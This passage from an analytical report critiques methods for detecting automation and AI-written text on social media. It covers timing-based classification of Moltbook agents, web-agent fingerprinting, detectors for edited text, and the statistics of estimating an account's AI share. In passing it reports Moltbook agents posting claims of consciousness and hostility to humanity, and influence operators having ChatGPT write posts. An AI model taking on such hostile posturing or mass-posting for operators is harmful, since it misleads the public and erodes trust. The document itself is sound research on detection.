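Fluctuation in daily scores can make a fully human account flip often. Suppose a person tweets every day for 30 days without automation, and each day BotHunter has an independent 10% chance of wrongly scoring her at 0.70 or above. The chance that two consecutive days get different labels is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Over 29 pairs of days, she would flip about 5.2 times on average, well over the flip threshold. A 10% daily error rate is plausible when the score for one day may depend on a handful of tweets.

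Ng and colleagues recognised that flips could be false positives, but argued that ignoring accounts with one or two flips controls for this and that errors should balance out in such a large dataset. Errors balance out only if they go in both directions equally often. For an account that never changes its behaviour, every error adds flips, and a larger sample would make the inflated percentage more precise without correcting it.

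They also noted that cyborgs flipped from bot to human about as often as from human to bot (3.59 and 3.61 times on average in the coronavirus data), and took this as support for their definition. But this would be true of any account, because an account must flip back before it can flip the same way again, so its two counts can never differ by more than one.

Ng and colleagues did not know for certain how any of the accounts was run. Two of the researchers examined a sample of the cyborgs by hand and agreed closely about which belonged to activists and which to well-known people. Their agreement does not show whether the accounts were automated, because a profile does not directly reveal what software its owner uses. Ng and colleagues concede that some bot-like phases may be social media managers retweeting.

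Even a perfect version of this method would find only accounts that alternate between two ways of working. It would miss someone who has a language model draft every reply and then posts each one by hand, because that person behaves the same way every day.

### Measuring regularity on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026, offers an unusual test of timing methods because its rules allow only AI agents to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to other software. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule to check the forum and decide whether to post or comment. But the owner can also tell the agent to post immediately, so observers disagreed about how much of the content was the agents' own.

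Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two cases by timing. Li argued that an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who intervenes will disturb the rhythm. The paper measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean allows comparison between an agent that posts hourly and one that posts daily.

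Suppose the gaps between an account's posts are 1, 2, 20, 3 and 24 hours, with a mean of 10 hours. The squared differences from the mean are 81, 64, 100, 49 and 196, which add up to 490. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of gaps) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 11.07 hours. Dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 1.11. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give 0.18. Perfectly regular posting gives 0, and posts that arrive at random at a constant average rate give about 1.

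Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and values above 1.0 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0, and 29.9% were in between. Another 46,094 agents had too few posts to classify. Li concluded that people were behind most of the viral material on Moltbook, including posts in which agents claimed to be conscious or declared hostility to humanity.

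The classification is unreliable for agents with few posts. In the example above, dividing by 5 instead of 4 when calculating the standard deviation (both are common) lowers the coefficient to 0.99, which moves the account out of the human-influenced group. An agent with exactly five posts has only four gaps, so its coefficient can't exceed 2 and it can never enter Li's "very irregular" category, however erratically it posts.

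### Regular people and irregular machines

The larger problem is that both halves of the inference can fail. If a woman schedules two posts a day at equal intervals, the coefficient of variation of those intervals is 0, so this method would class her as an autonomous agent even though she wrote every word and chose every posting time. Li acknowledges that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals, but treats this as something only a sophisticated operator would do. On ordinary social networks, publishing tools routinely include scheduling.

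Irregular posting is even weaker evidence of a person. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) replied to Li that "regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential". An agent might act off schedule because another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests, its owner ran out of credit with the model provider, or somebody closed the laptop it was running on.

An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule will still post irregularly if it sometimes decides not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. A more selective agent would look ambiguous even with no person involved. The table gives this case and three others, with the coefficients calculated from the definition.

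| Arrangement | Coefficient of variation | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person schedules two posts a day, 12 hours apart | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts one time in ten, at random | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| An agent posts every hour from 8:00 to 23:00, and its owner's laptop is off overnight | 1.29 | Human-influenced |
| An agent posts every 4 hours for 11 days, with a 68-hour outage after the fourth day | 1.57 | Human-influenced |

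It isn't clear what posting rhythm to look for. Li describes a heartbeat of four hours or more, which allows at most six wake-ups a day, yet reports that the agents classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a default heartbeat of 30 minutes and quotes an instruction telling agents to check Moltbook at that interval. It also identifies six changes to the platform's instruction files in 40 days, and reports that hard constraints such as rate limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately. When many accounts change their timing on the same day, the cause may therefore be the platform rather than their owners.

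### A shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no set of agents known to be acting alone or under a person's instructions, and so compared the timing classes with other signs of human involvement, including content, such as promotional language, and the kind of Twitter account that each agent's owner had. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.04 for both. Li took this to mean that the signals capture different dimensions of human influence, but it is equally possible that one or more of them don't capture human influence at all.

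The main validation was therefore a natural experiment. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on January 31, and the site reset every agent's login token before it returned on February 3. Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the return had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concluded that agents under human control had come back first.

But every agent needed a person to log it in again, so the order of return depends on how quickly owners noticed the restart, which need not be related to how they had run their agents. An owner who watches an autonomous agent closely could have reconnected it within minutes, while someone who types all of an agent's posts might have been asleep. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite account, attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents that needed no reconfiguration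 and resumed before people did.

Li puts the shutdown at about 44 hours, but the stated start and end times, 17:35 UTC on January 31 and 13:25 UTC on February 3, are 67 hours and 50 minutes apart. The "overall" figure of 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% of classified agents that had irregular timing. Using 54.8% as the baseline shrinks the difference between early returners and everyone else from 51 percentage points to 33.

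The shutdown may have produced the irregularity it was supposed to validate. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. If the outage was left in, any agent that posted both before and after it would have a gap of at least 68 hours, and the last row of the table shows how much one such gap matters. Agents that returned within six hours would be classed as irregular largely because they had also posted before the breach. Li's results for shorter periods fit this explanation. In the two periods after the restart, which contain no outage, 47.9% and 39.3% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Short periods also tend to make accounts look more regular, so the outage is probably not the only reason for the difference.

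Li completed the study in under three weeks and warned that errors may remain. The percentages measure how regularly Moltbook agents posted, and I wouldn't use them to estimate how many agents were autonomous.

### Comments faster than anyone can type

The speed of an account's actions is better evidence of automation than the regularity of their timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their data, counting comments as well as posts. The timing of 99 of them was irregular by the coefficient of variation, but this was because they acted in bursts. About 26% of the gaps between their actions were shorter than one second, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Li's thresholds would place these accounts among the most human-influenced on the site, though no person could post that fast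 by hand.

Li left comments out because agents often comment in reaction to others and would look irregular whether or not a person was involved. Leaving them out also discards much of the evidence of automation. For example, Li traced Moltbook's talk of AI consciousness to a January 28 post about error correction in several fields, and attributed the post to a person because of its author's irregular timing and sophisticated writing. The author appears to be an agent called Dominus, which Lewis studied separately. Lewis agrees that Dominus's posting times don't prove automation. But on the night of that post, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment.

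A burst like this shows that software submitted the comments, but a person could still have read them beforehand and released them together. Another agent in Lewis's study, eudaemon_0, produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days, sometimes publishing two long comments within a thousandth of a second. At ten seconds per item, one person could have read everything it wrote in about 99 minutes a day. Lewis considers human control of the account implausible, and it probably is, but the timing is stronger evidence that nobody posted the items by hand than that nobody approved them.

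Li identified four accounts as a bot farm that published 118,199 comments on February 5 alone. At about ten seconds per comment, one operator would have needed 328 hours. Li nevertheless suspected that one person controlled all four accounts, since they often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. This is possible because software can publish every comment while a person decides which posts to flood.

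Agents with a perfect heartbeat can also differ in how much they decide for themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that define a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners specify these much more tightly than others. One owner might instruct an agent to promote a particular cryptocurrency in every post, while another might tell it to discuss whatever it finds interesting. If both agents wake every four hours and post each time, their timing is identical, but the second makes many more of its own decisions.

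### What the platform can add

Besides timestamps, a platform has connection, browser and typing data. Two studies from June 2026 tested how well such data reveals web agents, which are language models that operate a browser by themselves.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that logged request timing, connection settings, browser headers, mouse movements and key presses. They ran six agent systems 30 times each, with the same instructions to visit seven pages and interact briefly with each page. They also collected visits from people and from conventional web crawlers. A simple classifier that combined these signals correctly identified the source of every visit.

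Key presses are the most relevant signal for a social media account because they relate to how text was entered. Two of the systems, AutoGen and Skyvern, submitted text with almost no key presses because they fill in the field directly. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents entered text one character at a time and generated roughly 40 to 70 key presses per session. Typing therefore doesn't indicate a person, although its absence can suggest software.

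The classifier's perfect accuracy is a limited result because it only had to recognise six known systems following one set of instructions on one website. Some signals also reflect circumstances that could easily change. For example, Kang and colleagues think a difference in encryption preferences came from the computers hosting the agents rather than from the agents themselves. With only three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms, was just above 60%.

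Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, reached a similar result with different websites. They could distinguish all six web agents they tested from people, and from one another, using network, header and browser data without analysing behaviour over time. The agreement between the two studies makes it more likely that a platform can recognise an agent operating a browser. Neither study covered the hybrid case, in which a person logs in, answers a few messages and then hands the session to an agent.

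API access is a less specific clue. On Moltbook, the person who held an agent's key could use it to post directly, and the breach exposed about 1.5 million keys, so a request sent through an API could carry text that somebody had just typed. Twitter once made the name of the posting application public, and BotHunter used it as a feature. Ng and colleagues recount that researchers studying Chile's 2017 presidential election noticed that some candidates' accounts posted partly through third-party tools such as TweetDeck. Such tools can publish a post that a person has just written or one that has been queued for a week, so the tool's name doesn't distinguish between the two.

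Platforms can also look for pasted text. In *GPT on the platform*, a June 2023 post, Stack Exchange staff member Philippe estimated that the programming site Stack Overflow was receiving 10 to 15 GPT-written answers on a typical day. The estimate relied on the drafts that the site saves while a user writes an answer. An answer pasted in all at once should leave fewer drafts than one typed and revised on the page. Philippe accepted that the method could be off, but not by "magnitudes".

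A short draft history doesn't show where an answer came from, because any pasted text can leave one. According to comments in Meta Stack Exchange's *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023), it was also unclear how using a ChatGPT browser extension would affect the number of drafts. Finding out whether a model wrote an answer requires evidence from the text itself.

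## Measuring how much of one post a model wrote

The wording of a post is often the only public evidence of how much a model edited it. Researchers define the extent of editing in at least six ways, and the same post can score 15% under one definition and 100% under another.

### How AI-text detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually picking one of the likelier ones. One family of detectors feeds a finished text to a language model and records the probability it gives each word. A word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and a word with probability 1/64 carries 6 bits. Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 average 1.5 bits, while four with probabilities of 1/4, 1/64, 1/8 and 1/2 average 3 bits. AI text tends to have a low average because the model that wrote it mostly chose words to which language models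 give high probabilities.

The average probability a language model assigns to a text's words is a crude test of whether a model wrote it, because an obscure topic makes any text less probable. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used refinement, checks whether the words are more probable than the alternatives a model would have generated in the same places. Binoculars compares scores computed with two different models.

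The other family is trained classifiers. Developers collect texts they know were written by humans or by AI and train a neural network to tell them apart. These classifiers usually do well on text that resembles their training data and worse on other text.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, judge detectors by the share of AI texts they miss and the share of human texts they wrongly flag (the false positive rate). Moving the threshold lowers one of these rates and raises the other. Many papers therefore report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

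### Why a yes-or-no answer fails on edited text

Much AI use produces text written partly by a person and partly by a model. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text.

The standard test of detectors on human writing polished by a model is APT-Eval, a dataset from Saha and Feizi's *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025). They took 300 human texts, including blogs, emails and speeches, and asked five models to polish each one in eleven ways, from "extremely minor" changes to altering 75% of the words. They then set the thresholds of twelve detectors to separate pure human text from pure AI text as accurately as possible. At those thresholds, most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched human texts.

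Very light polishing raised these rates sharply. GLTR, a probability test, flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts but 40.87% of those with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. In the paper's example, GPT-4o added one word, corrected one misspelling, changed some punctuation and capitals, and put asterisks around two film titles.

Heavier polishing made surprisingly little difference to how often detectors flagged a text. A RoBERTa-based classifier flagged 47.69% of texts with minor polish and 51.98% of those with major polish. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.07% of texts when the model was supposed to change 1% of the words, and 9.59% when it was supposed to change 75%. The dataset may partly explain this, because Saha and Feizi discarded polished versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, so some of the heaviest rewrites are probably missing. Only 14,704 of a possible 16,500 versions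 remained, including 2,026 of 3,300 for Llama2-7B, the smallest and oldest of the five models.

Flagging a text that a model only polished is an error if the goal is to find texts a model wrote, but correct if the goal is to find any text a model wrote or edited.

A detector with a finer scale would not necessarily place edited text between human and generated text, because editing changes style differently from generation. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measured 14 features of style in human texts, AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy (its words were spread more evenly). Editing barely raised the variety and slightly lowered the entropy. It mainly reduced the proportion of content words, a feature that matters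 little for recognising generated text.

A simple classifier using these features distinguished edited text from generated text with an AUC of 0.98, but edited text from human text with an AUC of only 0.80. A version of EditLens, a neural network designed to measure editing, did worse on the first task (0.85) and better on the second (0.97). A single scale from human to AI therefore loses information that an analyst could use.

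### Six definitions applied to one post

Suppose a woman writes this 40-word post:

> Council is cutting the 14 bus. My mum takes it to the clinic every tuesday and theres no other way for her to get there. They say nobody uses it but its always full when I'm on it. Who counted?

She might instead have asked a chatbot to polish it first:

> The council is cutting the 14 bus. My mum takes it to the clinic every Tuesday, and she has no other way to get there. They say nobody uses it, but it's always full when I ride it. Who counted?

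Or she might have written no draft at all, and typed only "Write a 40-word post against the council cutting the 14 bus":

> Cutting the 14 bus to save money would abandon the many residents who depend on it to get to work, school and medical appointments. The council should listen to passengers before deciding.

The simplest measure is the share of sentences labeled as AI-edited. In their paper on the OpAI-Bench test collection, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this label to any sentence they gave a model to rewrite. The polished post therefore scores 100%, even though the model left "Who counted?" unchanged.

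Shan and colleagues instead count the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the final text, and divide by the length of the longer version. If we ignore capitals and punctuation at the ends of words, the polished post needs 8 changes, so its edit ratio is 8/40 = 0.20. They set the ratio to 1 for text that a model generated from scratch.

**Distance in meaning.** Word counts don't distinguish a swapped synonym from a reversed claim. Thai and colleagues use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They measure the extent of editing as the distance between the lists for the original and final texts. They count distances under 0.03 as no editing, so a lightly polished post could count as fully human.

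EditLens estimates how much a model edited a text without needing the original, which it uses only during training. It was trained on 60,000 examples, built by having three commercial models edit human reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before 2022 using a collection of 303 instructions. From the final text alone, it predicts the distance between the original and the final text as a score from 0 to 1. When two cutoffs sorted the scores into human, AI-edited and AI-generated text, EditLens reached a macro-F1 (the average of the three classes' F1 scores) of 0.904. An earlier measure of this kind, the Polish Ratio in *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?*, was developed on pairs of paper abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them.

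Thai and colleagues also checked whether their distance matches human judgment. Three people who read a lot of AI text compared two edited versions of each of 100 texts and chose the more heavily edited one. Counting the distance as a fourth judge gave an agreement of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance is a reasonable but imprecise stand-in for people's sense of how heavily a text was edited.

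A single distance can be the same whether a model made light changes throughout a post or rewrote one sentence. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits editing extent into scope Q, the fraction of words that the model changed or added, and intensity M, the average size of those changes. Their product, S = QM, is the overall amount of editing. In the polished post, the affected words are "The", "she", "has", "it's", "I" and "ride", so Q = 6/40 = 15%. Deleted words don't count because they have no place in the final text. Two of the six are insertions, which have an intensity of 1 by definition. If the four substitutions average 0.3, then M is 0.53 and S is 0.08.

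MixDetect learns from EditLens's training data, with each edited text matched word by word to its original, and then estimates Q and M from a finished text. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.916 on the three classes, compared with the 0.881 that Bao and colleagues report for EditLens on the same test. The gap was much larger on emails, a type of text absent from training (0.865 against 0.674). However, Bao and colleagues ran a smaller version of EditLens, and Thai and colleagues' largest version scored 0.866 on emails from the same Enron collection. MixDetect's advantage may therefore be its word-level output, although this output estimates scope much better than intensity. For substituted words, the correlation between predicted and actual intensity was only 0.384.

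**Ordered classes.** Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, argue that the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process, which a similarity score can't capture. They use four classes:

- human-written;
- low AI involvement, where the model changes words but keeps the order and the facts;
- high AI involvement, where the model reorganises a person's draft or facts;
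- fully AI-generated, where the person supplies only a topic or direction.

The polished post belongs to the second class. To train their classifier, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produce texts in the three AI classes from 1,403 human texts, and labelled each result by the instructions they had given. Macro-F1 was 0.97 to 0.98 on news articles and 0.97 to almost 1 on five-sentence stories. On introductions to scientific papers, it was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Claude. The stories are closest in length to a social media post, but the training and test texts were produced with the same instructions, which real users would not use.

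**Position along an internal direction.** In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) run each text through Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, and record the model's internal activity after the last word. They use examples labelled only "human" or "machine" to find the direction in that activity that best separates the two classes, then score each text by its position along that direction. On APT-Eval, scores rose with the amount of polishing, although the training data contained no measure of it. The score has no natural units, so it can rank the three bus posts but can't give any of them a percentage. The paper doesn't compare the method with dedicated editing detectors.

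The table gives the values that can be worked out by hand.

| Definition | Human post | Polished post | Post from a one-line instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the model had to rewrite | 0% | 100% | No original sentences to count |
| Edit ratio | 0 | 0.20 | 1, by convention |
| MixDetect scope | 0% | 15% | 100%, by convention |
| Four classes | Human-written | Low AI involvement | Fully AI-generated |

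The definitions also cover the opposite case, in which a person edits a model's draft. Thai and colleagues found that after expert editors revised AI text, EditLens scores fell in 88.9% of documents, by 0.33 on average. MixDetect's overall scores fell in about two-thirds of cases on the same collection of texts. But when a model edited text that was already AI-generated, the two tools' scores moved in opposite directions. EditLens's average fell by 0.05, while MixDetect's average rose under each of the editing prompts that Bao and colleagues tried. Analysts should therefore be cautious about interpreting small differences between two high scores.

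### When the idea is human and every word is the model's

The third bus post matters most for studying influence operations because operators often work this way. The Data Center Bandwagon group, for example, decided what to blame for rising power prices and had ChatGPT write the sentences.

The definitions that cover such a post give it the highest score, but mostly by rule rather than by measurement. Because there is no original text to compare it with, Shan and colleagues assign it a ratio of 1, and Bao and colleagues label every word as fully edited. A score of 100% is accurate for the wording, but it leaves out the woman's opinion, her choice of target and her decision to speak.

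Now suppose she had given the chatbot these notes instead:

> 14 bus cut. People need it for work, school, doctors. Council should ask passengers first.

If the chatbot returned the same 40 words, ten of which appear in the notes in the same order, MixDetect's scope would be 30/40 = 75% instead of 100%. Under Zhao and colleagues' definitions, the post would move from "fully AI-generated" to "high AI involvement", because the person supplied the facts. Thai and colleagues call such text "homogeneous" mixed authorship, because the model put the person's ideas into words and nobody can sensibly assign each word to one author or the other.

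No detector can tell these two histories apart from the text, since the text is identical. Thai and colleagues express this limit mathematically. If X is the unknown original, y is the finished text and Δ is the distance between two texts, the best possible estimate is

f*(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y],

the average editing extent over all the histories that could have produced y. If the notes and the one-line instruction were the only possible histories and were equally likely, the best estimate of the scope would be 87.5%, which is wrong in both cases. More training data would make the average more accurate, but it wouldn't recover what the woman typed. Only the chatbot's records or her own could do that.

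The boundary is also blurred in the training data. Zhao and colleagues define the top class as text written from a topic or direction alone, but they produced it by asking the model to continue a short opening passage from a human text. They therefore didn't directly test text written from a one-line instruction.

### More AI editing can be harder to detect

If detectability rose steadily with the amount of AI text, an analyst could at least trust the scores to rank posts by how much AI text they contain. Bsharat and colleagues tested this with OpAI-Bench, for which models revised 15,722 human documents in eight steps, raising the share of AI-edited sentences from 0% to 15%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Each step built on the previous version and used one kind of edit, such as paraphrasing, compressing or expanding.

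On news articles, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.7% of the untouched human texts, 48.5% of the versions with 15% AI sentences, and only 23.9% of the versions in which a model had revised every sentence. An analyst using it would have rated the fully revised articles as more human than the originals. RADAR, a trained classifier, did better on student essays, flagging 28.8% of the untouched texts and 55.8% of the fully revised ones. But on government reports it flagged only 0.1% of the untouched texts and 0.4% of the fully revised ones.

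Chatbots asked to pick out the AI sentences also had trouble at intermediate coverage. On essays, Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score for AI sentences climbed to 65.5% at 40% coverage, dropped to 52.7% at 50% and rose to 81.5% at 75%. F1 for a class tends to increase as the class becomes more common, which explains some of the overall rise but not the drop at 50%.

The 50% step was also where the models compressed sentences. When Bsharat and colleagues held the share of AI sentences fixed and varied the type of edit, compression was generally harder to detect than expansion, probably because a model mostly removes words when it shortens a sentence and adds its own when it expands one. When they edited each version directly from the human original, without accumulated revisions, the dip became shallower but remained. Repeated revision therefore seems to have been one cause of the unstable detection,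 but not the only one.

By contrast, Thai and colleagues applied five AI edits in a row to human texts and found that EditLens's average score rose every time. Bsharat and colleagues did not test EditLens, so it is unclear how it would handle the compression step. This matters for social media because many posts condense something longer. One of EditLens's two training measures also ignores pure deletion, so it would record no change if a model cut a 200-word complaint to 40 words without rewording anything.

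### From essays to short posts in many languages

Most of these results come from English texts much longer than a post. Documents in OpAI-Bench average 426 tokens (roughly words) and have at least ten sentences. The public demo of *EditLens* works best on passages of 50 words or more, and the bus post is shorter than that.

Short texts are hard to measure because averages over few words are noisy. Suppose the surprise of individual words has a standard deviation of 3 bits, and treat the words as independent. The average then has a standard error of 0.15 bits over a 400-word article and 0.47 bits over a 40-word post. If AI text were on average 0.5 bits less surprising than human text, the gap would be easy to see in the article but about the size of the standard error in the post. Analysts can reduce the noise by combining many posts from one account, but they then estimate the AI share of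 the account rather than of any one post.

Quaremba and colleagues ran the most relevant test, on human and machine-generated social media posts in English, German, Russian and Chinese. EditLens had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.75, and Binoculars between 0.71 and 0.81. The team's own probes had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96, averaged over the model's layers. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 1,500 posts from the same source and language as the test posts. When the probes were trained on one language and tested on the others, their average AUCs were still 0.87 to 0.93.

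A detector with an AUC of 0.96 can still be unreliable for judging one post. If human and AI scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the probes' English AUC of 0.9565 would catch only about 54% of AI posts at a false positive rate of 1%. The test posts were also either human or machine-generated, so the test doesn't show how well a detector would measure the amount of editing in a Russian or Chinese post.

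Other evidence suggests that edited posts would be harder to measure. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) report in *TSM-BENCH* that text a model writes for a narrow task, such as summarising a passage for Wikipedia, resembles human writing more closely than text it generates freely. Newer models may also be harder to detect. Shan and colleagues' style features identified text from most of their open models with over 90% accuracy, but their accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini was 78.6%.

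### Polishing and translation by non-native writers

People who write in a second language have good reason to ask a chatbot for corrections, but doing so makes detectors more likely to flag their posts. If two people each wrote 100 posts themselves and one had GPT-4o fix small errors in every post, GLTR would flag about 41 of that person's posts and 7 of the other's, at the rates in Saha and Feizi's test. Commercial detectors also flagged many texts after extremely minor edits by Llama2-7B. ZeroGPT flagged 32.31% of them, Pangram 42.56% and GPTZero 64.71%.

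Saha and Feizi broke their results down by type of text and by polishing model, but not by the writer's first language. Their results therefore measure the effect of polishing on a text, and the larger effect on non-native writers is an inference from how often they are likely to polish. Probability tests may also misjudge non-native writers' unpolished posts, because writers with a small vocabulary tend to choose common words, to which language models assign high probability.

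Translation makes the definitions disagree even more. Suppose the woman writes the bus post in Russian and a model translates it faithfully into English. Hardly any word matches the original, so the edit ratio is close to 1. The facts and their order stay the same, which fits Zhao and colleagues' class of low AI involvement. A distance in meaning could be close to 0 if the model used to compute it handles both languages well. Someone designing a measure that starts from the finished English text would have to guess which of these answers the analyst wants.

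Saha and Feizi, Shan and colleagues, and Bsharat and colleagues all had models revise texts within one language. Their false positive rates may not apply to posts that a person drafts in Russian, for example, and a chatbot translates into English. This is a common way to use a chatbot, both for ordinary people and for many of the operators in the takedown reports.

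## Estimating the AI share of a whole account

Most detectors can't reliably judge a 40-word post, but an account may have hundreds of posts. To estimate the account's AI share, an analyst can run a detector on all of them and count how many it flags. The raw count will be inaccurate because every detector misses some AI posts and flags some human ones. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct most of the inaccuracy with simple algebra.

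### Correcting the flagged share

Call the AI share *a*, the detector's true positive rate T and its false positive rate F. The detector flags a fraction T of the account's AI posts and a fraction F of its human posts, so the flagged share *f* is

f = aT + (1 − a)F.

Solving for *a* gives

a = (f − F) / (T − F).

Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 70 of an account's 200 posts, a share of 0.35. The estimated AI share is (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 40%. This estimate corresponds to 80 AI-written posts, of which the detector flagged 64 and missed 16, and 120 human posts, of which it wrongly flagged 6.

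The analyst can't tell those 6 from the 64, so the estimate gives the rough number of AI-written posts but doesn't identify them. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) similarly notes that, in documents where the model's words carry a hidden statistical signal, estimating the overall proportion of AI text is easier than locating the human passages.

The count of 70 flags would also vary slightly with a different sample of 200 posts from the same account. The standard error of the flagged share is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) = 0.034. Dividing by T − F gives a standard error of 0.045 for the AI share, so the 95% interval is about 31% to 49%.

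Because of that division, a weak detector gives a wide interval, and a detector that flags human and AI text equally often gives no estimate. This is a risk with short texts. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, mixed human and AI sentences in known proportions and counted how many the detectors RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT flagged. The counts stayed almost constant whatever the proportion of AI text.

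Analysts usually know the false positive rate better than the true positive rate, because there is plenty of human text from before ChatGPT but nobody outside an operation has a labeled sample of its AI text. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) derives the same formula for word frequencies in scientific papers and points out that setting the true positive rate to 1, its maximum, gives a lower bound on the AI share. For the example account, that is 0.30/0.95, or about 32%.

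### How wrong error rates change the answer

The 31% to 49% interval assumes that the two error rates are exactly right for this writer. The table shows what the same 35% flagged share would mean under other rates.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimated AI share | Interval, 200 posts | Interval, 2,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 40% | 31–49% | 37–43% |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 31% | 21–41% | 28–34% |
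| 0.50 | 0.05 | 67% | 52–81% | 62–71% |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 57% | 38–76% | 51–63% |

With ten times as many posts, the intervals shrink to about a third of their width, but they still center on very different estimates depending on the assumed error rates. If the true positive rate is 0.50 and the analyst believes it is 0.80, 2,000 posts will produce a narrow interval around 40% for an account whose AI share is 67%. Unknown error rates can therefore matter more than the number of posts.

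Random errors on single comments should average out over millions of them, as *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues, but a detector's false positive rate does not fall as the sample grows. A detector that flags 5% of human comments will flag about 50,000 of every million human comments, so the flagged share will still be 5% when the AI share is zero.

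The error rates in the table are well within the range that researchers have found. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open detector from Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages archived before 2022, almost all of which people must have written. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Pangram's newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 sampled old pages, so the open detector's flags were errors, not early AI text.

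If bilingual accounts behaved like bilingual pages, the estimated AI share would change substantially. With a true positive rate of 80% and 35% of posts flagged, the estimate is 40% at a false positive rate of 4.5%, but 13% at a false positive rate of 28.5%.

The open detector's true positive rate was just as unstable. It ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across English test collections and was only 0.36 on other languages. Some of the collections came from the same source as the detector's training data, and Visokay and colleagues calculated that including them would have made their final estimates about 20% too low.

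The rate of false flags also varies between writers. Liang tested seven widely used detectors on essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors classed more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Those detectors date from the GPT-3.5 period, and newer ones may be fairer. Still, if a detector wrongly flags 35% of what a particular person writes, the 70 flagged posts in the example imply an AI share of zero.

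The interval may also be too narrow because it treats the 200 posts as independent. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within websites, probably because a site's template set off the detector. An account that ends every post with the same slogan could have the same problem. If the 200 posts carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 28% to 52%.

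### Measuring the error rates on the same account

The natural remedy is to measure the rates on text as similar as possible to the account's own. The best source for the false positive rate is whatever the account posted before late 2022. Visokay and colleagues similarly used pre-2022 pages as a control group for the web.

Estimating the true positive rate requires AI text that resembles what the account posts. For example, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) sampled 300 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT, had four language models write a matching post from each real title, and scored the real and generated posts with the same detector.

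Suppose an analyst did both for the example account, and the detector flagged 5% of 300 old posts and 80% of 100 model-written imitations. Accounting for the uncertainty in both rates widens the interval only slightly, from 31–49% to about 30–50%. A few hundred well-chosen control posts improve the estimate more than thousands of extra posts from the period under study.

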